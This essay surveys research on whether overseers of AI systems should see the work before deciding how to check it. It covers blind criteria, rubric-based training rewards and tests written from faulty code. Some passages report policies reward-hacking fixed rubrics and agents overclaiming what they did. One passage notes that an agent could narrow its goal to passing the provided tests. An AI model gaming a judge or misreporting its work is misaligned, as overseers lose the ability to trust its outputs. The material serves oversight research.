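# Should an overseer see an AI system's work before deciding how to check it?

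## What an overseer can see, and when

Oversight of an AI system means checking its work before people rely on it or developers use it to train the next version. People do some of this checking, and other AI models do much of the rest. Checking gets hard when the system is better at the task than the overseer, whether a person or a model. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. An overseer has to choose how to check the work, and can make that choice before or after seeing it.

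A programmer reviewing a patch, a proposed change to a program, may have a description of what the patch should do. She can write tests from the description before opening the patch, or she can read the patch first and aim her tests at whatever looks weak. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared the two orders with five language models as the test writers. Models first wrote programs for tasks from three public collections, and the researchers kept the programs that gave wrong outputs but failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests written from the description alone caught the fault in about 25% of cases, compared with about 14% for tests that the models wrote after the faulty program, in the same conversation.

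Researchers call the AI system whose work is being checked the *policy*. The *overseer* is the person or model that checks the work, and is also called a judge when it gives a verdict or a score. In a *blind check*, the overseer decides some part of the check before seeing the work, while in a *sighted check* the overseer decides that part afterwards. In a *sequential check*, the overseer first writes something down, such as their own answer or a list of criteria, and then looks at the work. Writing it down matters because an unrecorded first opinion can shift towards the work without anyone, including the overseer, noticing. Some forensic laboratories follow this order and call it sequential unmasking.

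Researchers use the word "blind" for different things, so it needs to be clear what the overseer can't see. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a "blind" verifier reads a coding agent's history and the text of each action the agent might take next, but not the output each action would produce. By the definitions above, that verifier is sighted about the proposed actions but blind about their results.

### Four decisions inside one check

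An overseer makes at least four decisions when she checks a system's work: what counts as good work (the criteria), what the right output would be (the expected answer), which parts or inputs to examine (where to look), and whether the work passes (the verdict). She can time each decision separately, so calling the whole check blind or sighted is usually too coarse.

A software test combines a choice of where to look, which is its input, with an expected answer, which is its assertion about what the program should output. Konstantinou and colleagues measured the two largely separately. They counted a fault as triggered when a test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct reference program, and as detected only when the test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fault least but detected it most.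 So the models that had read the faulty code picked inputs that revealed the fault but then, it seems, wrote down the wrong expected output. The researchers did not grade the assertions directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of code lines they ran explains the gap. If that reading is right, seeing the code made the models' expected answers considerably worse but did little harm to their choice of where to look.

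An overseer can also write criteria before or after seeing the work. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes a verifier program from the task alone. It has no reference answer (a solution supplied for comparison), so it sets both the criteria and the expected answers without seeing the work. In *CriticGen* (2026), a model reads the question and the answer together, then writes a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring) to fit the faults that this particular answer might have.

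A verdict reached without seeing the work has one good use, as a baseline for measuring how much seeing the work helps. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines a prompt-only monitor, which predicts from the task prompt alone whether the policy's behaviour will have some property of interest. The benefit of reading the policy's reasoning is the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitor that also reads it and the best possible prompt-only monitor. More often, the overseer decides in advance only the rule for reaching a verdict, such as how many checks the work must pass before she accepts it.

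*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking the finished runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task by running commands. The procedure deliberately combines criteria written without seeing the work with checks planned after seeing it. One model writes the acceptance criteria. It sees only the task and some data about the files as they stood before the run, not the record of the run, the final answer or the finished files. Otherwise an agent could narrow its own goal, for example to "the provided tests pass". Other models, which can also see the finished files, read the record, break the agent's argument into separate claims and plan checks for each claim. Further models run the checks and review the evidence. An ordinary program then turns the results into a verdict, using rules the designers fixed beforehand.

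Sun and colleagues tried this on 36 terminal-command tasks that each had both successful and failed recorded runs. The procedure ranked a successful run first, counting ties for first, on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score the transcripts. They did not repeat the trial without the blind part, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the blind criteria.

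One of the procedure's errors shows why the expected answer needs attention separately from the criterion. The task was to rank some documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. The criterion, that the delivered document must really be the fifth, was sound. But the checking model identified the fifth document from the agent's own recorded ranking, which was wrong, and so certified the wrong answer with a score of 0.9998. When the researchers put a stronger model in every role, the procedure abstained instead of accepting the answer. However, both models accepted a database-recovery run after checking its contents against the database that the agent itself had repaired.

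### What a designer can show or withhold

An overseer can almost always see the task, since without it there is little to check the work against. The overseer can also see the final output, which may be an answer, a patch, or a set of files as an agent left them.

Many policies also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a designer can choose whether the overseer sees it. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of small models that run their input through the same layers several times, monitors that see only the actions do much worse than those that see only the reasoning and those that see every message.

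The policy's claims about its work are separate from the work itself. For example, an agent may state in its closing message that it read every file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares such reports with a record of the files whose contents reached the agent, and distinguishes agents that admit a gap from agents that don't mention it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, decided at random whether a judge of code patches saw the agent's own final message. Wrongly accepted patches did not rise when the judge saw it, although one would expect confident closing messages to persuade judges.

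The last thing an overseer may see is other people's verdicts, which are present more often than a designer might expect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge in real use seldom receives only the work it has to judge. Its prompt may already include a note from an earlier human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a rubric written with a particular failure in mind.

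*RuACT* (2026) specifies that its judge sees the question, the public final answer and the numbered criteria, but not reference answers, other responses, the criteria's weights or the policy's hidden reasoning. Limits like these are harder to enforce than they seem, because comments inside a patch can contain the policy's claims and a run's log can include quotes from an earlier reviewer.

### The overseer's ignorance and the policy's

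All of this concerns what the overseer does not know about the work. The policy can also lack information about the coming check, whether or not the overseer has seen the work.

A test is a blind check if its makers write all the questions before they see any answers. It is blind whether they publish the questions or keep them secret, but the policy can see the questions in advance only if they publish them. A sighted check can also be predictable. An overseer who always opens the file the policy changed most has looked at the work before choosing what to check, but a policy that learns this habit can put its doubtful changes in other files.

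*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a case in which the overseer sees the work and the policy still cannot prepare for the check. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser uses the schedule to list every requirement it must meet: the records must show that the speakers and the room are free at the time of each session, and no person or room may be booked for two sessions at once. She finishes the list before the model begins to defend its schedule. Then she draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, compares them with the original records, and keeps her tally hidden from the model.

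Suppose a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws that pair of sessions, the schedule fails the check whatever the model replies. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw exposes a fault with probability at least 1/*J*, provided the organiser makes no mistakes. The draw protects her because the model could not predict it when writing the schedule or influence it afterwards.

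The overseer may still follow up on answers that sound odd. Zhang and colleagues let the questions adapt to the dialogue as long as the rule for acceptance stays fixed and each round that counts as evidence includes a random draw with a preset probability λ. Each of these rounds then has at least a λ/*J* chance of catching a false claim, even if the adaptive questions catch nothing.

### How a first look misleads

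*Anchoring* occurs when a value someone has already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, retold in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who had seen it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

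*Confirmation bias* is seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours what one already believes. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a judge confirms that all 200 rows of a database have moved to their new location, but still fails the run because of a note that an expert had found it incomplete.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, as when a nurse trusts a monitor's normal reading even though the patient is plainly unwell.

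*Contamination* happens when errors in the work carry over into the check meant to find them. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a Java function that should treat two texts with the same characters as equal, but wrongly reports a difference when they are stored as different types. A model that saw the faulty function wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

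Unlike the other problems, contamination doesn't require the overseer to defer to anyone. An overseer who has no opinion about the quality of the work can still copy an assumption from it. The remedies therefore differ, since withholding earlier verdicts doesn't prevent contamination and hiding the work doesn't protect the overseer from a reviewer's misleading note.

Extra information can also correct an overseer. Brown and colleagues count both *harmful flips*, where the added information turns a correct verdict wrong, and *helpful flips*, where it turns a wrong verdict correct. Withholding the information prevents the helpful flips as well as the harmful ones.

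### The cost of not looking

The main argument against blind checks is that they can waste effort. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) observes that a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module has less capacity left for the fragile one. An overseer who chooses where to look without seeing the work cannot tell which modules are fragile, and may use all their capacity on modules with nothing wrong.

If the conference schedule has 20 requirements and a single conflict, a random draw misses the conflict 19 times in 20. The organiser would need 59 passed draws in a row to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, but she could read the entire list in 20 checks. Random draws work well when a false claim breaks many requirements at once. When it breaks only one, she would do better with a reliable hint about where to look.

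Sun and colleagues report a fault that a fixed check missed in this way. A benchmark task asked for a fast routine to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector (the direction it stretches most without turning) and the corresponding eigenvalue (the factor by which it stretches that direction). For each matrix size, the benchmark's correctness tests always used the same random example. An agent wrote a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails on some inputs whose entries differ hugely in scale, and it received full marks. A checking model with access to the delivered code tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the shortcut violates the condition stated in the task. The criterion was blind because it came straight from the task, but the checking model could use the code to search for a bad input.

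Blind criteria can have gaps, because whoever writes them has to foresee what the work will look like. To find these gaps, *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write a deliberately weak response that still satisfies the existing rubric. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists the response's faults, and another model turns the valid ones into new criteria. Criteria written in advance can also be too strict. Sun and colleagues' system rejected a correct video-processing program for importing `sys`, a standard Python module, because the task had named only three other libraries. *Veritas* tries to prevent such errors by having the model check, before it writes each assertion, whether a correct solution written in a different but equivalent way would still pass.

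## Writing the criteria before or after reading the outputs

People who write criteria in advance tend to change them once they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* after watching nine developers evaluate lists of entities, such as company names, that a language model had extracted from tweets. The developers used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes tests for each one, as code or as instructions to a judge model. While it ran, the developers marked a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool kept the tests whose results best matched their marks.

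Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave only "Nike", and had to rethink what the criterion about hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

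Two participants chose to grade some outputs before picking any criteria. Both found this useful, and one said that grading had turned up rules that weren't in the prompt. But people who graded first still refined their criteria as they went on.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that a longer session would have helped, since participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them and new outputs would keep arriving. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task, and no one checked whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. The study does show that drift causes a practical problem, since one participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. An evaluator who changes a criterion halfway through has to regrade the earlier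 outputs, or early and late outputs will face different standards.

### What changes after reading

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria both before and after participants read the outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay people who had once used a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three scenarios, such as advice on a breakfast cereal or a hint for a half-solved equation. Participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes adding to and revising them after reading three outputs from different models. Five language models did the same exercise.

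Participants wrote roughly as many criteria after reading the outputs as before, but on different subjects. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an output was easy to understand before reading, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 each to 0.6. The experts had started from what a professional ought to do, and reading the outputs turned their attention to presentation.

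Dietitians also caught errors in the outputs. After one output recommended carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out that advice. Another wanted the output to call a cereal's added sugar "high" instead of "likely high" once it passed 20% of the recommended daily amount.

The language models mostly wrote criteria that described the outputs they had read. After reading the algebra hints, one model required the response to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, because the outputs had solved the equation that way. For the same nutrition scenario, a model required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. People also copied features from the outputs. A dietitian who had shown no interest in layout asked for bulleted lists after seeing some.

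Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model writing criteria after reading a flawed output can anchor on the flaws and turn them into requirements. They recommend that experts write their criteria from the task alone and return later, if the budget allows, to look for errors and omissions. Lay users can write theirs while they test the product. Models should write criteria only before they are given any output.

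The warning is based only on reading the criteria. Nobody scored outputs with either set to see which gave better results. Everyone also went through the two stages in the same order, so they may have made some of the changes just because they had more time to think. The models were from 2024 and received only minimal instructions. Still, I see no reason in the study to doubt the basic pattern, which matches the copied assumptions that Zhao and colleagues described in software tests.

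### When a revision is learning and when it is contamination

A new criterion can fill a gap in the original list, or it can carry a fault from the work into the check. One way to tell is to ask whether the evaluator could defend the criterion to someone who knows the task but has never seen the output. The dietitian could defend hers, because in her professional view carb cycling is a bad recommendation for this client whether or not a model suggests it. The algebra criterion is harder to defend, because there are other good ways to begin. One of the teachers wanted hints to offer alternatives such as finding a common denominator, and a hint that took only that route would fail the model's criterion.

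The proper-noun case is harder to judge. If whoever uses the extracted entities can tolerate a few stray common nouns, "most" describes the need more accurately than "all" did. If they can't, the two participants lowered the standard because the outputs kept missing it. Their marks don't show which of these happened. When an output prompts a revision, the revision probably deserves more suspicion if it lets that output pass than if it makes it fail, because letting it pass also saves the evaluator trouble.

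An evaluator can make these cases easier to sort out later by keeping the original list and writing a reason beside each change. She can also revise the criteria using one batch of outputs, then score a fresh batch. This guards against criteria that fit the quirks of a few outputs, but it won't catch a mistake the policy makes every time, since the fresh batch will contain it too.

### Rubrics as training rewards

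More is at stake when developers use the criteria to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt several times, a judge or a program scores the answers, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended questions, the score often comes from a rubric. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. A common training algorithm then compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers get the same score.

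*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives a small example of how a fixed rubric fails. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 9, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers both score 9 out of 9. One tells the reader to bubble the gas through limewater, explains that calcium carbonate makes it milky, and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The other gives the same instructions but ends by noting that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acidic conditions, which doesn't help anyone do the test.

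Suppose a model reads both answers and adds a criterion, with a weight of 3, that the response should leave out facts the reader doesn't need for the test. The concise answer now scores 12 out of 12 and the padded one 9, so the next update favours the concise answer. Rezaei and colleagues obtained a criterion much like this in practice, which asks the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

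The same example shows how reading the answers can go wrong. Rezaei and colleagues treat the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a good feature that the fixed rubric fails to reward. The remark is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion that rewarded it would train the policy to repeat the error.

### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each training step, the current policy writes eight answers, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, one from each source, and turns the differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates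 are removed. The judge then scores the answers with the old and new criteria together before the policy is updated.

The extracting model is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the two responses and not to draw on its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria close to what the policy does, but it also means that if neither response mentions sulphur dioxide, the extracting model is not allowed to add a criterion about it.

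Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a short proof. They assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and that the rubric contains some of them. If *g* is the training update that the complete list would produce and *g′* is the update from the rubric, then |*g* − *g′*| ≤ *S* × *W*, where *W* is the total weight of the missing criteria and *S* measures how sensitive the policy's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding missing criteria reduces *W*, which lowers the bound on the error. The proof only covers criteria that belong on the true list, so the bound leaves out the error added by a false criterion, like the one about limewater.

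The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, one general and one scientific, and compared several ways of extending the human rubric. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a rival answer, and one version of AlpacaEval corrects for answer length. GPQA is a set of hard science questions with known answers, and its scores come from the models trained on the scientific prompts.

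| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubric only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
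| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat the human rubric on every measure here. The largest gain, from 46.4 to 55.0 on AlpacaEval, shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after correction for length. Much of that gain may therefore come from longer answers, even though the method is meant to discourage padding.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a policy that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, they run a search on each question and give the results to a language model, which writes permanent criteria. During training, the policy makes several attempts at the question. The rubric-writing model then reads all the attempts, including their search results, and adds more criteria. It adds positive criteria to reward useful information that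 some attempts found and the rubric lacks, and negative criteria to penalise bad behaviour, such as copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look accurate.

The list would grow without limit, so Shao and colleagues prune it. They discard any added criterion on which all the attempts score the same, rank the rest by how much the scores vary, and keep only the top few. This keeps the reward informative, but scores can vary a lot on a criterion that is wrong or trivial. Pruning also discards a criterion against a serious error if every attempt contains that error, because all the attempts then score the same on it.

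In a comparison lasting up to 2,500 training steps, adding the evolving criteria to the permanent search-based ones raised the average score on three benchmarks by as much as 2 points. The gain grew as training went on.

### Rubric writers that don't see the answer they will grade

Two later projects adapt the rubric differently, by training the model that writes it. This model sees only the prompt, not the answers its rubric will grade, but its reward depends on how well its earlier rubrics worked on the policy's answers. It can therefore learn which kinds of criteria are useful for grading this policy.

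In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the policy and the rubric writer both learn at every training step. The policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is that answer's average score across all the rubrics. The writer's reward for a rubric has four equal parts: how far the rubric spreads the answers' scores apart, how much its criteria differ in subject, how closely it resembles a rubric prepared in advance, and whether the policy can use it to improve its answers.

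Ding and colleagues trained on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on its hardest cases. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 28% of the available points after training with the fixed rubrics and 37% with EvoRubrics. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 38% and 42%. They also reran OnlineRubrics, which scored 8% with the smaller policy and about the same as the fixed rubrics with the larger one. I wouldn't read much into the 8%, because each experiment ran once and one bad run could account for it.

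In a version of the method without the prepared rubrics, the smaller policy still reached 34% on HealthBench, but it earned only 42% of the points on another set of medical questions, compared with 56% before any training and 61% with the full method. So the rubric writer apparently needs something outside its loop with the policy to keep its criteria sensible.

They also tested the writer on RubricBench, which measures how often a rubric leads a judge to pick the one of two answers that people prefer. Training raised the smaller writer's accuracy from 48.9% to 51.9% and the larger one's from 50.0% to 52.4%. Guessing would score about 50%. Rubrics can evidently help to train a policy even when they are poor guides to which of two answers is better.

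*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with training the policy and the rubric writer in fixed turns. With fixed turns, all the answers to a prompt received identical scores in 27% to 32% of cases for the first 800 steps, and in 44% by step 1,000. The paper's method, RACE, checks whether the answers in each nearly tied group actually differ. If they are much the same, RACE skips the group. If they differ, the rubric has failed to distinguish them, so RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the rubric writer's next round of training, where the writer gets a higher reward for rubrics that widen the gap between the two.

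One weakness of RACE is that it treats the saved answer the old rubric scored higher as the better one. The old rubric barely separated the answers, so its ordering may be close to arbitrary. If that order is wrong, the writer learns to produce rubrics that favor the worse answer by a larger margin.

The results suggest that this doesn't happen often enough to undermine the method. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding, compared with 71.3 for fixed turns and 71.0 for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompts, with no adaptation. When Chen and colleagues trained the writer on randomly chosen cases instead of the saved failures, the average fell to 71.4, so learning from the rubric's own failures seems to help.

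### How policies exploit a rubric

The case for changing rubrics during training depends on how badly fixed rubrics go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on fixed rubrics and had a panel of three stronger models from different companies check the results. They distinguished two ways a policy can gain points without getting better. The judge may misapply a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

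To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria it had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share of those marks that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Three kinds of error were about equally common. Judges accepted part of a compound requirement as the whole, credited claims the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the required point.

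A better judge doesn't help with gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

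Mahmoud and colleagues think the mix of criteria in the rubrics explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations from one training run per set-up, and nobody reran the training with more weight on errors to test the explanation.

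Still, the explanation accounts for why rubrics written in advance go wrong in this direction. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or wander. Reading the policy's answers shows which of these problems actually occur. The negative criteria in DR Tulu are designed to catch problems found this way, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test those criteria.

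Trainers can also try to fix rubrics without anyone reading the answers. They can add general requirements to every rubric, which improved some results slightly and worsened others in the comparison by Rezaei and colleagues. Or they can repair the rubric before training starts by using invented bad answers, as *Rubricon* does.

A trainer can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly so. Trainers can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop trusting the judge, but not to find what is missing from the rubric,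 because the panel's score uses the same rubric.

These findings also affect how far to trust the gains from adaptive rubrics. Shao and colleagues compared evolving and permanent criteria only on benchmarks scored with rubrics, and Ding and colleagues report their largest improvement on HealthBench, which is also scored with rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues classified HealthBench's criteria, 76% of the weight again rewarded content. Ding and colleagues also used the same judge model for training and testing, so some of the apparent improvement could be skill at satisfying that judge. This objection applies less to the results for OnlineRubrics on GPQA and for RACE on its benchmarks, because a program can check the answers to most of those questions. Those gains are also smaller, at about 2 points.

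### Sight, extra criteria or search?

The writer of an adaptive rubric has usually seen some of the policy's answers, but the rubric is also longer than a fixed one, and in DR Tulu the writer has search results too. The published comparisons only partly support crediting the gains from adaptive rubrics to seeing the answers.

A longer list of criteria doesn't seem to be enough to raise the score. When Rezaei and colleagues added general criteria to the human rubrics, the policy's score on unseen prompts with human rubrics fell from 61.0 to 59.4, while OnlineRubrics raised it to about 63. But the general criteria were the same for every prompt. In the missing comparison, the extracting model would see the prompt and the human rubric, but no answers, and write eight further criteria for that prompt. Rezaei and colleagues did train on criteria that a model wrote from the prompt alone, but these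 replaced the human rubric instead of extending it. Until someone runs the missing comparison, extra prompt-specific criteria remain a possible explanation for much of the gain from OnlineRubrics.

Seeing a single answer helped little. Criteria from single answers raised the score on unseen human rubrics to 62.9, about as much as OnlineRubrics did, but lowered GPQA accuracy below that of the untrained policy. Criteria from pairs did better on GPQA and on both tests with a judge model. Comparing two answers probably makes it easier to notice what matters, and perhaps harder to mistake an incidental feature of one answer for a requirement. The result is confounded, though, because the single answers all came from the untrained policy, while every pair included an answer from the current one. The pairs therefore also gave the extracting model more recent information about what the policy was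 doing.

Shao and colleagues properly tested whether search improves the criteria. They trained the same starting model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed criteria, none of which drew on the policy's answers. The starting model averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks. After training, it averaged 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search. Searching first therefore added about 1 point, mostly from the medical benchmark and one on general research questions.

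The further gain of up to 2 points from evolving criteria is harder to attribute, because the rubric writer saw the policy's answers and its search results together. In one run that comes close to separating the two, the writer saw only the final answers, and the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when the writer saw everything. But this run also used a much weaker model as both writer and judge, which could easily account for the difference.

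EvoRubrics and RACE add a different kind of evidence, since their writers improve without reading the answers they will grade. Ding and colleagues also tested a writer that never changed, and it produced a better policy than the fixed physician rubrics did, though not as good as the full method. Some of the benefit in EvoRubrics therefore does not come from adapting to the policy. It may come from averaging over several rubrics for each prompt, which reduces the effect of any one badly chosen criterion.

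I think seeing the policy's answers probably helps, mainly by showing differences that nobody thought to write down, but how much it helps is still unknown. The experiments give no reason to drop the criteria written from the task. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu both keep those criteria throughout training and only add to them, and EvoRubrics did much worse outside its training benchmark without prepared rubrics.

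The added criteria carry the same risk as in the limewater example, where a writer who knows only what the answers contain mistakes a false statement for a strength. Search partly protects against this by giving the writer another source of facts. In DR Tulu, however, only the permanent criteria come from a search that the designers set up. The writer of the evolving criteria works with what the policy's own searches returned, so it may never see evidence the policy didn't search for.

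## Testing and reviewing code

If a software tester works out a test's expected output from the requirements, a faulty program fails the test. But if she gets the expected output by reading the program, she may record the program's faulty output as correct, and the program will pass.

The Java function from the definition of contamination, `StringUtils.equals`, shows how this happens. It should treat a `String` and a `StringBuilder` that both hold "abc" as equal, since Java uses both types of object to store text. The faulty version compares them with a `String` method that returns true only when the other object is also a `String`, so it returns false for this pair. A model that had read the code wrote a test expecting false. This test is worse than no test because it fails once a programmer repairs the function, which makes the repair look like the mistake.

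Zhao and colleagues also showed the model a description of the function instead of the code. This time its test expected true, which exposes the fault.

### Running every test on two versions

To find out how often models copy faults, Zhao and colleagues took 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. Eleven language models wrote the tests, and two of them did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran each test on the faulty version and on the fixed one. A *misguided test* passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, so it treats the buggy behavior as correct. A bug-finding test does the reverse.

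Many sound tests pass on faulty code, because faulty code behaves correctly on most inputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, counted every test that passed on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. The newer study corrected this by running the tests on the fixed code too. Of the tests that passed on faulty code, 94% also passed on the fixed version, and only 6% were misguided.

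The older study's figures on test accuracy don't depend on that measure. Huang and colleagues had models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, write tests from a task description, either alone or with a program. Averaged over three sets of programming problems, 72% of the tests were right with the description alone, 74% with a correct program added, and 47% with a faulty one. So the faulty program made the tests less accurate even though the prompt also contained the right requirement.

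In the Defects4J study, 3.8% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code were misguided and 3.0% found the bug. When the models saw the fixed code instead, 0.5% were misguided and 8.5% found the bug. All these rates are low because most tests don't exercise the one behaviour that differs between the versions. In practice, the fixed code isn't available until the bug is gone, but the comparison shows how much working from faulty code harms the tests.

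Stronger models were no safer. Those that reasoned step by step wrote misguided tests 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the others. Models that wrote a higher share of bug-finding tests when given fixed code also tended to write a higher share of misguided tests when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. Perhaps a model that follows code closely reproduces its behaviour whether or not that behaviour is correct.

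### Taking the code away

Zhao and colleagues then varied what the test writer saw. All four prompts included the method's context, such as its name, its parameters and the other methods in the same class. One prompt added the faulty code, one added a description of the method, one added both, and one added neither.

| What the test writer saw | Misguided tests | Bug-finding tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with a bug-finding test |
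|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code only | 3.8% | 3.0% | 62 | 45 |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 48 | 73 |
| Both | 3.8% | 3.2% | 61 | 52 |
| Neither | 1.6% | 2.5% | 29 | 55 |

The figures are averages over all the models, and the last two columns are out of 318 methods. Adding a description to the code changed little, and the gain came from replacing the code with the description.

In the last row, writers who saw neither the code nor a description caught the bug in more methods than writers who had read the code, apparently by guessing from the method's name and surroundings. But their guesses were often wrong. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% for writers who had the description. A team that used such tests would spend much of its time on false alarms.

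The descriptions came from the faulty code, so the table is not a clean comparison of blind and sighted testing. A model first read the method and summarized its purpose, with an instruction not to quote the code because it might contain bugs. A second prompt then asked for tests without showing the code. The results therefore depend on whether the fault carried over into the summary.

One method in the study builds a piece of HTML from the text of a tooltip. The correct version escapes the text, replacing characters that would break the HTML, but the faulty version does not. The first summary said that the text passed to the method "should be properly escaped", which made escaping the responsibility of the code that calls the method. Three of the tests that followed were misguided, and none found the bug.

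The researchers then tried a stricter prompt, which asked the model to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before writing the summary, and to describe how the method would behave once corrected. The new summary described the method as escaping the text, and five tests found the bug while none was misguided. Across all the models, the stricter prompt cut the share of misguided tests to 1.9% and raised the share of bug-finding tests to 5.0%, with at least one bug-finding test for 87 of the methods. However, the share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%, because the model sometimes described corrections for faults that did not exist.

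When the model searched for faults in the same way but could still see the code while writing its tests, 3.9% of the tests were misguided and 3.1% found the bug. These rates are nearly the same as those for a model that simply read the code. Warning testers that the code may be wrong evidently does little while they can still see it.

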